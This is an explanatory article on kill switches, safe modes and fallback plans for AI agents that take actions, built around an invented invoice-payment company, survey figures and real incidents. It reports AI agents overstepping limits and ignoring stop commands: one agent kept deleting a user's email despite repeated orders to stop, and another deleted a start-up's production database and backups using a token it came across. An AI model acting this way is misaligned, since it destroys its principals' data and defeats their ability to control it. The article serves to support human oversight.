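# Safe modes and kill switches for AI systems that act

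## What it means to stop an AI system that acts

Safe modes and kill switches let operators take back control of an AI system that has begun to misbehave or that they no longer trust. A kill switch shuts the system down. A safe mode tightly limits what the system can do so that only the most necessary work continues. Both ideas are older than today's AI. Refineries and chemical plants have equipment that halts a process when conditions turn dangerous, and a spacecraft that detects a serious fault runs only minimal functions until engineers on the ground work out what went wrong.

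Safe modes and kill switches are worth having for AI because many AI systems now take actions. An *action-taking AI system* is one whose outputs change something in the world (money, files, machines) without a person carrying out each step. An *agent* is an action-taking system that is built on a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), chooses its own steps, and uses software tools such as a database or a bank's payment service. In his office's press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu described a move "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions". His examples included financial transactions and transportation.

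Stopping an AI system that only answers, such as a chatbot, does little harm because the user loses a reply and nothing outside the conversation has changed. Stopping a system that acts leaves the world in whatever condition the system had brought it to. A payment may have left the company's account without being recorded in its books. A chemical reactor keeps producing heat even if nothing is adjusting the coolant. An action that has begun but not finished when the system is stopped is called an *in-flight action*, and a busy system nearly always has some.

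Stopping is usually the cautious thing for a car to do, but a car stopped on an expressway is a hazard. On the night of March 31, 2026, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan received reports that numerous driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops, stranding some passengers on an expressway, and that there were minor collisions. The doors still opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online's version of the Reuters story. Police reported no injuries.

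### The basic terms

A *safe state* is a condition of the whole process, not only of the AI, in which harm is acceptably unlikely for a stated time. The definition covers the whole process because a robotaxi with its motor off may be in perfect order while the road around it is unsafe. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because no state is free of risk. The definition includes a time limit because most safe states don't stay safe. A car on the hard shoulder may be safe enough for half an hour, but it is much less safe if it is still there after dark.

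A *safe mode* is a way of running, prepared in advance, that limits what the AI may do while essential work continues. A *full shutdown* ends all of the AI system's actions and computation. The *kill switch* is the mechanism that forces a full shutdown, whatever the AI is doing. The *trigger* is the automatic condition or human decision that starts a safe mode or a shutdown.

The *fallback* is everything that takes over the work when a trigger cuts the AI's authority: the safe mode, simpler software and people. *Manual operation*, in which people do the work without the AI, is one part of the fallback. A kill switch is not part of it, because it can remove the AI but cannot take over tasks such as paying an invoice or steering a car to the roadside.

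A *scoped stop* covers only one action, agent, customer or tool. The *stop time* is the time from the decision to stop until the last harmful action can no longer take effect. This can be well after the AI itself has stopped, for example if a bank is still processing orders the AI sent.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

Triggers depend on somebody or something noticing the trouble. Engineers also plan for trouble that goes unnoticed by asking what a machine will do on its own when a part breaks.

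In a *fail-safe* design, a failure leads to the safe state. In an elevator, for example, tension in the cable holds the brakes off, so if the cable snaps, the brakes grip the rails. Nobody has to detect the break or press a button. The passengers are stuck between floors, but they are safe there for as long as a technician needs to reach them.

A *fail-operational* design is for a service that must keep running after a failure. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air when an engine fails, so its designers give it more than one engine, each with its own controls and fuel feed, so that it can fly on to an airport.

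AI systems that act often fall somewhere between the elevator and the airliner. A company can stop paying its suppliers for an hour without much harm, but not for a month. The Wuhan cars stopped where they were, as an elevator would, when they needed to keep going long enough to reach the side of the road. It helps that only the service has to continue, so clerks or a much simpler program can take over from the AI. They may be a better reserve than a second copy of the same AI, which would probably share the fault that made people distrust the first.

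### How factories stop a machine

For industrial machinery, engineers have already written down the different ways of stopping. The standard is IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016) is its current main edition. It has three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a robot maker's page for its customers, gives in plain words:

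- **Category 0:** cut the power at once.
- **Category 1:** bring the machine to a halt under control, then cut the power.
- **Category 2:** bring the machine to a halt under control and keep the power on.

Cutting the power immediately is the safest choice in a fire, but it can also cause damage. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024) gives the example of a cold mill, where metal sheet runs under high tension. If the power is cut suddenly, the sheet stays under tension and may break. A controlled stop gradually reduces the tension first. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, adds that immediate power cuts combined with mechanical braking wear out the brakes, which makes the next stop less safe.

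The controlled stop has a different weakness, which matters a good deal for AI. It relies on the machine's own drive electronics to slow the motors, and manufacturers do not normally build those electronics to the standard of a safety device. DGUV warns that if they fail during an emergency, the machine may coast to a stop uncontrolled or even speed up. DGUV considers this unlikely because a fault would usually have shown up in ordinary production, but it still calls for a reliable timer that cuts the energy when the time scheduled for the stop is up.

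Keeping the power on suits a machine that has to be ready to move again, or one whose hydraulic oil must keep circulating. But the machine could then move when it should not, so DGUV accepts this kind of stop for protecting people only if a safety system monitors the standstill. This kind of stop also cannot serve as an emergency stop. According to the standard, as quoted in a product manual from the motor maker JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1 and must override all other functions in all modes.

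One robot can have both kinds of stop. On Universal Robots' arms, the red emergency stop button brings the robot to a controlled halt and then removes the drive power. A "safeguard stop", typically triggered when a light curtain or scanner detects something, holds the robot still with the power on and monitors that it stays still. Afterwards the robot may resume automatically or wait for a manual reset, depending on the installation. An emergency stop, by contrast, stays in force until a person resets it by hand, as another robot maker, ABB, specifies. Under the German guide, even releasing the button must not restart the machine, and somebody has to give a separate start command.

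### Safe mode and full shutdown compared

Safe mode and full shutdown differ in the same way as the safeguard stop and the emergency stop. In safe mode, the AI may keep its power but lose most of its authority, and something outside it has to check that it stays within the authority it still has. A full shutdown also removes the power, either at once or after an orderly wind-down. Unlike a safeguard stop, in which the robot does no work, a safe mode is meant to let some work continue.

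An invented example illustrates the difference. AI agents pay a company's supplier invoices around the clock, at a rate of 1,200 an hour, or 20 a minute. The average invoice is $500, so the company pays out $10,000 a minute. Of the invoices, 15% are urgent, or 180 an hour. Twelve clerks are on shift, and each can pay 20 invoices an hour by hand, for a total of 240 an hour.

Suppose a supervisor notices that some payments meant for suppliers have gone to other bank accounts. She does not know whether a software fault, fraud or the agents themselves caused this.

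If she orders a full shutdown, the agents start no more payments and the clerks take over. They can process 240 invoices an hour, which covers the 180 urgent ones with 60 to spare, provided they can tell which ones are urgent. The remaining 960 invoices that arrive each hour have to wait. The shutdown can also interrupt payments already under way. An agent checks the invoice, sends an order to the bank, and then records the payment in the company's books. If the shutdown comes after the order but before the record, the bank pays and the books still show a debt. A clerk who finds that invoice on the unpaid list will pay it a second time.

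An orderly wind-down would let each agent finish its record before stopping, as the cold mill lets down its tension. But that means relying on agents the supervisor has just stopped trusting. The drive electronics pose the same problem, and the remedy is much the same. A time limit is enforced from outside the agents, and when it expires the power is cut even if they haven't finished.

In a safe mode she might instead take away the agents' access to the bank but let them keep reading invoices and picking out the urgent ones, while the clerks check and make every payment. This saves the clerks the sorting but leaves the agents some influence. An agent that has gone wrong can still show a tired clerk a false account number or push a fraudulent invoice to the top of the pile.

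| | Safe mode | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps running | Essential work, with the AI under limits and people or simpler software doing the rest | Only what people and simpler software can do without the AI |
| What authority remains with the AI | A short list fixed in advance, such as reading and sorting but not paying | None |
| What evidence survives | Stored logs, and the AI's working memory if the system is still running | Whatever reached storage outside the AI before the cut |
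| What can still go wrong | The AI misuses the authority it has left, or the limits do not hold | In-flight actions stay half done, and work piles up or goes unattended |
| How work resumes | People give authority back in steps while the system runs | People settle the half-done actions, then restart the system deliberately |

In the row on evidence, the safe mode has the advantage only when the logs are stored where the AI cannot write, because an AI that is still running can alter or delete records it has access to.

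### Why "kill switch" misleads

People who write about AI sometimes use "kill switch" to mean more than a mechanism that forces a full shutdown. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts from the industrial meaning, a way to quickly shut down the processes behind an ongoing harm. The policy proposals it describes extend the term to restrictions on what an AI system does, and the bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to throttle or suspend a system as well as shut it down.

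In the term "kill switch", "switch" is the more misleading word. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley says most people picture a factory with one big switch that shuts off every machine. For AI, he says, the switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". The practical reason, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), is that strong AI systems run across many computers, so a company can turn off individual servers but can't shut down the whole system from a single point.

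Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that cutting off an AI system locally is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, and that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. He called doing the same worldwide almost impossible. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objects to the kill switch metaphor, and finds it "reductive" to boil a web of interconnected technologies down to a single switch.

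These views conflict less than they seem to. Vermeer is right about a system whose owner knows and controls every machine it runs on, which ought to be true of the invoice company. If its agents run on several servers, the company needs a list of those servers and a way to cut them all off together, neither of which is unusual. But Baker's objection applies even there, because pulling the cable cannot call back the orders already at the bank or show the clerks which invoices are urgent. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School gave Hall a better description, "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate and safely degrade a system, though he thinks this is useless to a company that has not settled its policies beforehand.

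Even in a factory, an emergency stop does not always halt everything. DGUV allows the builders of very large robot systems to divide the emergency stop into sections, so that each button halts one part of the line. The builders must make the sections recognisable from the layout, put signs at the buttons and train staff in what each button does. If a neighbouring section would be dangerous if it kept running, the button must stop that section too.

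AI systems need the same kind of division, at more than one level of hardware and software. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that disconnecting one chip is very different from disconnecting a data centre, and that a broader cut may do more collateral damage. A customer misusing a commercial model calls for a narrow measure, while an agent that has escaped its test environment without its operators' knowledge may call for several broad ones at once. Products already divide stops this way but keep the old name. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. Most of those are scoped stops. Even the widest works by blocking the credentials that agents need to do their jobs, which can stop an agent from acting while it keeps computing.

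## Why the fallback must exist before automation grows

A company can have a good kill switch and still suffer nearly all the harm a faulty agent can do. Someone has to notice the fault before using the switch, and invoices keep arriving after the agents stop. Monitoring, human oversight and incident plans depend on the same sequence: someone notices the fault, the agents are stopped, and the work still has to be done. Some people who plan for AI failures conclude that these measures are mostly reassurance without a reliable fallback. That is roughly right for monitoring and oversight, but it undervalues safeguards that prevent the AI from doing damage in the first place.

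### The chain from fault to safe state

Take the invented invoice company again, whose AI agents pay 1,200 supplier invoices an hour at an average of $500 each, and suppose an agent starts sending money to the wrong accounts. To prevent the rest of the loss, a person or a monitoring program has to notice. Somebody, or an automatic trigger, has to decide to stop the agent while there is still money to save. The stop has to work. Finally, the company has to end up in a safe state, with clerks paying the urgent invoices and nobody paying a half-finished one twice. The chance of getting through all of this is a product:

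**P(harm prevented) = P(noticed) × P(decided in time | noticed) × P(stop works | decided in time) × P(state is safe | stop works)**

The upright bar means "given that", so each probability covers only the cases where every earlier step succeeded. A network failure that delays the alarm may also block the stop command. In that case, a stop that works 99% of the time in drills on a healthy network will work much less often in a real fault. Multiplying success rates from separate tests would hide this dependence.

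Assume for now that the end state is always safe, so the last factor is 1. Suppose the company notices 95% of its faults, decides in time in 90% of those cases, and has a stop that works half the time. It then catches 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50, or about 43%, of its faults. The table compares this with two possible improvements. The company, the probabilities and the number of faults are all invented.

| | Noticed | Decided in time | Stop works | Faults caught | Get through, of 10 a year | Get through, of 30 a year |
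|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 43% | 5.7 | 17 |
| Better monitoring | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 45% | 5.5 | 17 |
| Better stop | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 81% | 1.9 | 5.6 |

Better monitoring gains two percentage points, while the better stop nearly doubles the share of faults caught. Even if the company noticed every fault and always decided in time, it would catch only half of them, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. Better monitoring would help more in a company with a dependable stop and nobody watching. So the formula supports improving whichever factor is weakest, which won't always be the stop.

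An incident in February 2026 makes a stop that fails half the time seem plausible. Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta AI on getting AI systems to do what people intend, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to ask before acting. According to *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms, the agent lost that instruction when its software condensed the earlier conversation, and it then began deleting her messages. Yue noticed and repeatedly told it to stop, without effect. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a weblog, reproduced her account of running to the computer that hosted the agent "like I was defusing a bomb". She ended the program there, which worked. Yue could hardly have done better at noticing the problem and deciding to intervene, but her first attempt to stop the agent was only a message, so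 it depended on the agent to carry it out.

The driverless taxis in Wuhan failed at the last step in the chain, by stopping where it was not safe. If only 80% of the invoice company's stops left it in a safe state, the 43% in the table's top row would fall to 34%.

### What growth does to the chain

The simplest reason to build the fallback first is that expansion multiplies the faults the chain misses. Suppose the company triples its volume to 3,600 invoices an hour. If faults rise in proportion, there are 30 a year, and with a stop that works half the time, 17 of them get through. If the company first improves the stop to 95% reliability, it can triple its volume and let through 5.6 a year, about as many as before it grew.

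It is also optimistic, because it holds the probabilities constant while the volume grows. The same supervisors would have three times as many alerts to look at, and they would probably miss more or decide later. The clerks are an even clearer problem. The 12 on shift can pay 240 invoices an hour, which covers today's 180 urgent ones. At triple the volume, 540 urgent invoices would arrive each hour, so a shutdown would leave 300 of them unpaid every hour. The clerks can cover the urgent work only up to a total volume of 1,600 invoices an hour. Above that, the state after a shutdown soon stops being safe, even though the kill switch itself hasn't changed.

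The fallback is also harder to add afterwards, because by then the company may have moved the clerks to other jobs, and those who remain may have lost the habit of paying invoices by hand.

In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 74% of respondents expected their companies to make at least moderate use of AI agents by 2027. But about 80% of the organisations surveyed lacked mature ways of governing agents, such as clear limits on what an agent may decide alone and real-time monitoring.

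### Real and fake fallback

An organisation can easily mistake a fake fallback for a real one. A *fake fallback* appears in slide decks and risk registers, usually as a line saying that staff will revert to manual processing, but nobody has ever tried it. A *real fallback* has explicit conditions for taking control away from the AI. Staff know exactly who may do so, and they have practised the switch to manual or reduced operation. Managers have also watched a team keep the work within acceptable limits without the AI, at least in an exercise. One blunt test is whether the organisation could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week.

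At the invented company, the fake version would be a policy stating that clerks take over if the agents fail. It might look sound until somebody tried it and found that the clerks' bank logins had expired, or that the agents had been doing all the sorting, so no one else could tell which 15% of the invoices were urgent. The real version would be a record of a particular shift when the company took the agents offline, showing how many invoices the clerks paid and how many urgent ones they missed.

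The distinction also separates permission from ability. A supervisor may be authorized to press the stop button but not know when to press it or what her colleagues should do in the ten minutes that follow.

Advocates of tested fallbacks also claim that proven control makes the other safeguards meaningful when an AI system is faulty, compromised or switched off. The chain makes this claim fairly exact, because a real fallback raises the last two factors, which multiply everything that monitoring and oversight achieve. In the table's top row, noticing and deciding succeed together in 86% of faults, but the unreliable stop fails in half of those cases. If the stop never worked, even perfect monitoring would prevent none of the company's losses.

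"Mostly reassurance" is therefore a matter of degree. The phrase fits when the stop works and leaves the system in a safe state less than half the time. A stop that works half the time would be exactly at that threshold if the end state were always safe. If the end state is safe only 80% of the time, the combined rate falls to 40%. Applying the phrase to a particular company requires knowing how often its stop works and how often the end state is safe, and hardly any company has those numbers.

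### How many agents can anyone stop?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent count, covers 30 prominent agents on the market at the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four could run autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n.

The researchers based these figures on public documents and correspondence with the companies. They ran no tests, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments, so some documented stops might not work and some agents might have stops that the documents don't mention. The more telling finding is that on some business platforms, supervisors can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A supervisor with doubts about one agent will hesitate to halt them all. Two of the five agents that work through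 a web browser, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to intervene once a task was running.

Surveys of organisations that use AI are less encouraging. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 such professionals. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. A further 32% thought they could do it within 60 minutes, which is long enough for the invented company to make 1,200 payments worth $600,000. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting AI down.

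Some respondents may not know the answer because they work far from the people who run the AI, so their organisations may still be able to halt it. But not knowing delays the response in an emergency. ISACA says an organisation's resilience is "weaker than it may appear on paper" if it can't quickly answer who may halt an AI process, when, and how fast.

A TechInformed guide for security chiefs reports a survey in which 56% to 59% of organisations had adopted measures such as monitoring and human review, but only 37% to 40% had measures to contain an agent, such as kill switches and network isolation. Six in ten could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. If these answers are typical, organisations have been improving their oversight of agents even though their ability to stop them is weaker.

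Some of the more alarming figures deserve less weight. The headline figure in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* comes from asking 230 US bankers which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. Kill-switch protocols made up 34% of the answers and reporting AI failures to regulators made up 38%, but a bank can name its kill switch as its weakest area and still have one.

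*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) provides the fullest record of what happens when an AI system does harm. It draws on about 1,400 entries in the same public catalogue that lists Yue's case. Two language models from rival companies classified each incident separately, and Perez resolved their disagreements by rules fixed beforehand and by personal review of the hard cases. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 incidents, and in 972 of those (80%) nothing stopped the system. A built-in technical cutoff ended only 32. Institutions, such as the developer, a regulator or a court, stepped in far more often than cutoffs did. Sometimes the victim stopped the system, as when the AI company Hugging Face shut out intruders in July 2026 without knowing that they were OpenAI's own test agents.

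The catalogue collects things that went wrong, and a stop that quietly prevented harm is unlikely to be reported, so the 80% doesn't measure how often stops fail. The breakdown of the 972 incidents is more useful. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system but failed to notice the problem or decide to act. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but nobody had built the means or nobody had the authority to use it. For most kinds of AI, the missing piece was authority, but among the most autonomous systems it was the technical means in 30 of 35 cases. Most of those 30 were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents, so this is weak evidence about systems that pay invoices. Before Perez stepped in, the two models gave the same answer on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60% of incidents, so the classification is also shaky.

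None of this work measures how likely a stop is to work once somebody decides to use it. Given the findings, a pessimistic guess seems reasonable until an organisation has tested its own stop.

### Safeguards that work without a fallback

The chain leaves out much of what keeps AI systems safe. A company's expected loss in a year is the number of faults, times the share that get through, times the average loss from each one that does. Monitoring, oversight and the fallback all reduce the share that get through. Narrow permissions, spending limits and reversible actions reduce the other two terms, even if nobody is watching and no stop exists.

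At the invented company, 5.7 faults get through each year. If tighter limits halved the loss from each one, the yearly loss would equal that from 2.9 full-size faults. The better stop alone would reduce it to the equivalent of 1.9, and the two together to 0.9. Spending limits can therefore reduce losses even without a fallback behind them, so it is wrong to dismiss them as "reassurance" when there is none.

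Prevention also has weaknesses, mainly because a limit has to leave room for normal work. The agents pay 28,800 invoices a day, worth $14.4 million. A daily spending limit has to be at least that high, so it would not catch a fault that redirected one payment in ten. A cap on the size of each payment would not help either when the stolen payments average $500 like all the others. A list of approved bank accounts that only clerks can change would work better because it would block payments to unapproved accounts, but the agents could still pay a genuine supplier twice.

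A limit that works also creates a need for a fallback. If the agents reach their spending limit at three in the afternoon, someone else has to pay the urgent invoices that arrive at four. The better a company's limits are at halting suspicious work, the more often it will need clerks who can take over.

Developers don't document preventive measures especially well. Staufer and colleagues found evidence that nine of their 30 agents run in some kind of isolated environment, and found no documented guardrails against harmful actions for nine. In ISACA's survey, 36% of respondents said that people at their organisation approve most AI actions before they take effect.

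### Harm that outruns the stop

An AI system can do harm before anyone has time to stop it. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, along with the backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the agent needed only one request to the company's cloud provider. No supervisor could have noticed the deletion, decided to stop it and intervened in time.

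The objection is sound for sudden harm like this, which a stop can do almost nothing to limit, but a lot of harm builds up slowly enough for a stop to help. The invented agents pay three invoices, worth $1,500 in total, in nine seconds. If a fault misdirects their payments, the company loses up to $10,000 a minute, and it saves up to that much for each minute sooner it stops them.

Designers can slow some harms that would otherwise happen all at once. Perez proposes that the law require an interval between the instruction and the irreversible effect for certain actions, so that a transfer waits before it settles, or a deleted file stays recoverable. If the invoice company's bank held each payment for 30 minutes, 600 payments worth $300,000 could still be cancelled at any moment. But the delay helps only if somebody notices the fault within half an hour and has a working way to cancel. This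 safeguard therefore depends on the chain, unlike a list of approved accounts.

Delaying an action is not a workable safeguard in traffic. Perez discusses a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry trailer that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky. Protection against this kind of harm has to come from the car's design and from limits on where it may drive itself.

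The PocketOS case also shows how preventive limits can fail. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent used an access token it had come across, and the company had not realised that the token allowed deletions. Part of that account comes from the chatbot's description of its actions, so the details are uncertain. The company assumed a limit that did not exist, much as other companies have a fallback only in their written plans.

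The data eventually came back, but PocketOS and its customers first went through a 30-hour outage. A stop could not have helped them, but a fallback would have. A rental firm with last night's bookings on a printed sheet can still hand over cars in the morning. When harm happens in seconds, an organisation reaches a safe state only afterwards, and how long that takes depends on what it prepared.

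### Complacency

A fallback may also make people careless. Perez reviews research which found that people who supervise automated systems tend to defer to the machine even when it is wrong, and that their attention fades when the process rarely needs them. Perez also cites a study by Ben Green of 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that the policies make those algorithms seem legitimate by promising a check that people cannot actually perform. Similarly, a manager could approve more automation than she otherwise would because the clerks are there to take over.

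In the invoice example, improving the stop from 50% to 95% cuts the faults that get through to about a third. If the company responds by tripling its volume, about as many faults get through as before, so it is no safer, though the extra volume may well be worth having.

Going without a fallback would not keep supervisors alert. The research on fading attention is about supervisors in general, who get bored whether or not there are clerks in reserve. A company that relies on monitoring alone has the same inattentive supervisor and less to help it when she misses something. Some stops don't need an alert person, because the machine halts itself before calling for one.

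Complacency is most dangerous when the fallback is fake, because the manager feels protected when she isn't. A tested fallback gives her some grounds for confidence, and the test results are often disappointing enough to make her more cautious. A company that finds its clerks can process only 150 invoices an hour, when the plan assumed 240, is unlikely to expand automation the next day. The risk of complacency is a good reason to count extra automation as a drawback of having a fallback, and to let the test results determine how fast automation expands.

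### The claim that survives

Monitoring, human oversight and incident plans prevent continuing harm only in proportion to how reliably the system can be stopped and how safe a state the stop leaves behind. Where nobody has tested either, an organisation should give these measures little credit as protection. They still help with repair, since a company with a good record of its wrong payments can ask for the money back. "Mostly reassurance" is therefore too strong as a general verdict on safety measures without a fallback.

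Limits on permissions, spending and irreversible actions are useful in their own right, and they protect against harm that takes seconds better than any stop mechanism could. A fallback is still needed because essential work has to continue when those limits block the AI.

The fallback must come before the expansion because faults increase with volume, while the number of clerks stays the same until the company hires more. The invoice company should have seen its stop work before it gives the agents more invoices, and it needs more clerks, or simpler software to help them, before volume passes 1,600 invoices an hour.

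## Choosing the state to fall back to

Before an organisation can build a fallback, it has to decide what state the process should end up in once the AI loses its authority. For many systems the right state is off, but for others being off becomes dangerous within minutes. Some states are also safe for one machine but not for a hundred at once. Choosing well mostly means asking a few routine questions in order.

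### The procedure

1. List everything in the world that the system controls.
2. For each item, ask what happens if the AI stops now, and what will have happened after a minute, an hour and a day.
3. Compare the possible end states and pick the one that stays safe longest, counting the risk of getting there.
4. Check what that state depends on, especially power, the network and people.
5. Ask what happens if every unit enters it at the same time.

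The list should name the things the system affects rather than the software it runs on. For a company whose agents pay invoices, it would include the money in the bank account, the payment orders already at the bank, the entries in the books, and the order in which clerks see the invoices. It should also include anything the system holds steady, such as a coolant valve it adjusts every few seconds. People tend to forget these items because they don't seem to change until the system stops adjusting them.

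The four times in the second step matter because some harms take longer to appear than others. In the invented invoice company, agents pay 1,200 invoices an hour (20 a minute) at an average of $500 each, and 15% of the invoices are urgent. Each of the 12 clerks on shift can pay 20 an hour by hand. If the agents stop now, the only immediate problem is the few payments that have reached the bank but not the books. After a minute, 20 invoices are waiting, three of them urgent, and no supplier has noticed.

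After an hour, the clerks can keep up with the urgent invoices only if they know which ones they are. If they take invoices as they come, they pay 240 an hour, including only about 36 of the 180 urgent ones, so 144 urgent invoices go unpaid every hour. After a day, even with a full shift of clerks working around the clock, 23,040 invoices worth about $11.5 million have piled up. If the clerks sorted them correctly, none of these was urgent on arrival, but some will soon become urgent.

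The company therefore has at least two fallback states to choose from in which the agents are off and clerks take over. The arrangement can last a day or more if the clerks have a list of urgent invoices that they can open without the agents' help, but it starts to fail within the hour if they don't. A simple program that sorts invoices by due date might be enough to produce the list.

It helps to compare end states by imagining each one under bad conditions. A hazard analysis for automated driving from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, defines a hazard as a system state that could lead to a loss under the worst external disturbances. By that definition, a car parked across a quiet lane at noon is already in a hazardous state, because a lorry could come round the bend.

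The fourth step catches the common mistake of picking a state that relies on the thing whose failure set off the trigger. If the most likely trigger is a lost network connection, the safe state can't involve waiting for instructions over the network. If the invoice company keeps its list of urgent invoices on the agents' server, a full shutdown also takes the list offline.

### Three classes of system

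Systems that act fall roughly into three classes. Some can safely stop at once. Others can safely stop only after an orderly finish, as a cold mill has to release its tension before anyone cuts the power. For the rest, the service has to continue in some form. The table works through one example of each: an agent that sends marketing emails, a program that trades shares, and a system that adjusts the insulin dose of a person with type 1 diabetes.

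| | Marketing emails | Algorithmic trading | Automated insulin delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Stopping at once is safe | Safe only after an orderly finish | Service must go on |
| What the AI controls | Which emails leave the queue | Orders at the exchange and the shares the firm holds as a result | How much insulin a pump delivers |
| If it stops now | Unsent emails stay in the queue | The exchange can still fill open orders | The pump needs a dose rate from somewhere else |
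| After a minute | No change | Prices have moved and nobody has adjusted the firm's holdings | No noticeable change |
| After an hour | No change | The firm may have lost a lot of money | If the pump has stopped too, blood sugar may be rising |
| After a day | A special offer may have expired | The firm has carried the risk overnight, while the market was closed | With no insulin at all, the patient may be in mortal danger |
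| State that stays safe longest | A paused queue | Orders cancelled, then holdings sold or offset | The pump delivers a preset background rate and the patient handles meals |
| What that state depends on | Almost nothing | A link to the exchange, willing buyers, and a trader with authority to act | Battery, insulin, clear tubing, and a patient who knows about the change |

A kill switch is most likely to give a false sense of safety in trading. The natural design cancels every order the program has placed, which stops it from buying or selling more. But the firm still holds whatever the program had already bought, which traders call an open position. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program has bought $20 million of one oil company's shares and is about to place an equal bet against a rival, so that a fall in the oil price would cost the firm little. If the kill switch fires between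 the two trades, the firm is left with a $20 million position and no protection. If the shares drop by 3% before anyone deals with them, the firm loses $600,000.

Closing the position also takes skill, because selling everything at once pushes the price down. The firm has just stopped trusting the program that would normally spread out the sales, so it needs a trader to do this, or a much simpler program that can only reduce positions.

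People who rely on insulin pumps need insulin continuously. Pumps generally use fast-acting insulin, so the body has little in reserve if the flow stops, and dangerous acids can build up in the blood within hours. Patients can manage for a while without AI adjusting the dose, since people used pumps with preset rates long before software did this. But a kill switch that cut power to the pump itself would be worse than most software faults.

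Many systems belong to more than one class. The invoice agents can abandon most unpaid invoices immediately, but they must bring payments they have started to an orderly finish and keep making urgent payments. It is better to classify each item on the list rather than the whole system, and then design the fallback around the most demanding item.

### The minimal risk condition

Engineers who build self-driving cars call the state a car should fall back to the *minimal risk condition*. The term comes from J3016, the standard in which the engineering association SAE International defines the levels of driving automation. According to the definition reproduced in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), it is a condition to which a person or the driving system may bring the vehicle, after performing the "fallback", to reduce the risk of a crash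 when a trip "cannot or should not be completed". In J3016, "fallback" covers only how the driver or driving system responds when normal automated driving has to end, not what people and services do when they take over later.

Whether a person or the system is responsible for bringing the car to a minimal risk condition depends on the level of automation. At Level 3 the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over and is expected to bring it to that condition if needed. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) states that at Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to do this itself. Robotaxis are Level 4, which means they drive without human help but only under set conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city. The same edition allows designers to limit a car's speed and movement during the fallback.

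*Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry from the British standards body BSI, lists reasons why a car might have to abandon a trip: a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, leaving the conditions it was designed for, or a person not responding to a request to take over. BSI considerably weakened its definition of the condition that year. The January version described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised", but by June this had become a "stable, stopped condition" meant to "reduce the risk" of a crash. Drafts of new UN rules on automated driving similarly use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate because a car can reduce its risk and still be in danger.

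The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) treats a wide shoulder, with the emergency flashers on, as a generally accepted place for a self-driving car to stop. Stopping in a lane of moving traffic is the hard case. To handle it, the Stanford analysis separates the condition that a Level 4 system must be able to reach from the condition that a particular car actually ends up in. A car that can't reach the required condition has failed, but it should still do what it can to reduce the risk.

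Regulators have mostly left open where the car should stop. Under guidance drafted for the UN rules, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The guidance lists stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible end states. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) doesn't settle the question, because it is meant to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative".

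The minimal risk condition has two gaps compared with the safe state that engineers of whole processes would want. It describes the vehicle but little of the road around it, and it sets no time limit. A vehicle stopped in its lane may meet the definition yet be safe for only ten seconds. Three events show what can happen after such a stop.

### Cruise, October 2023

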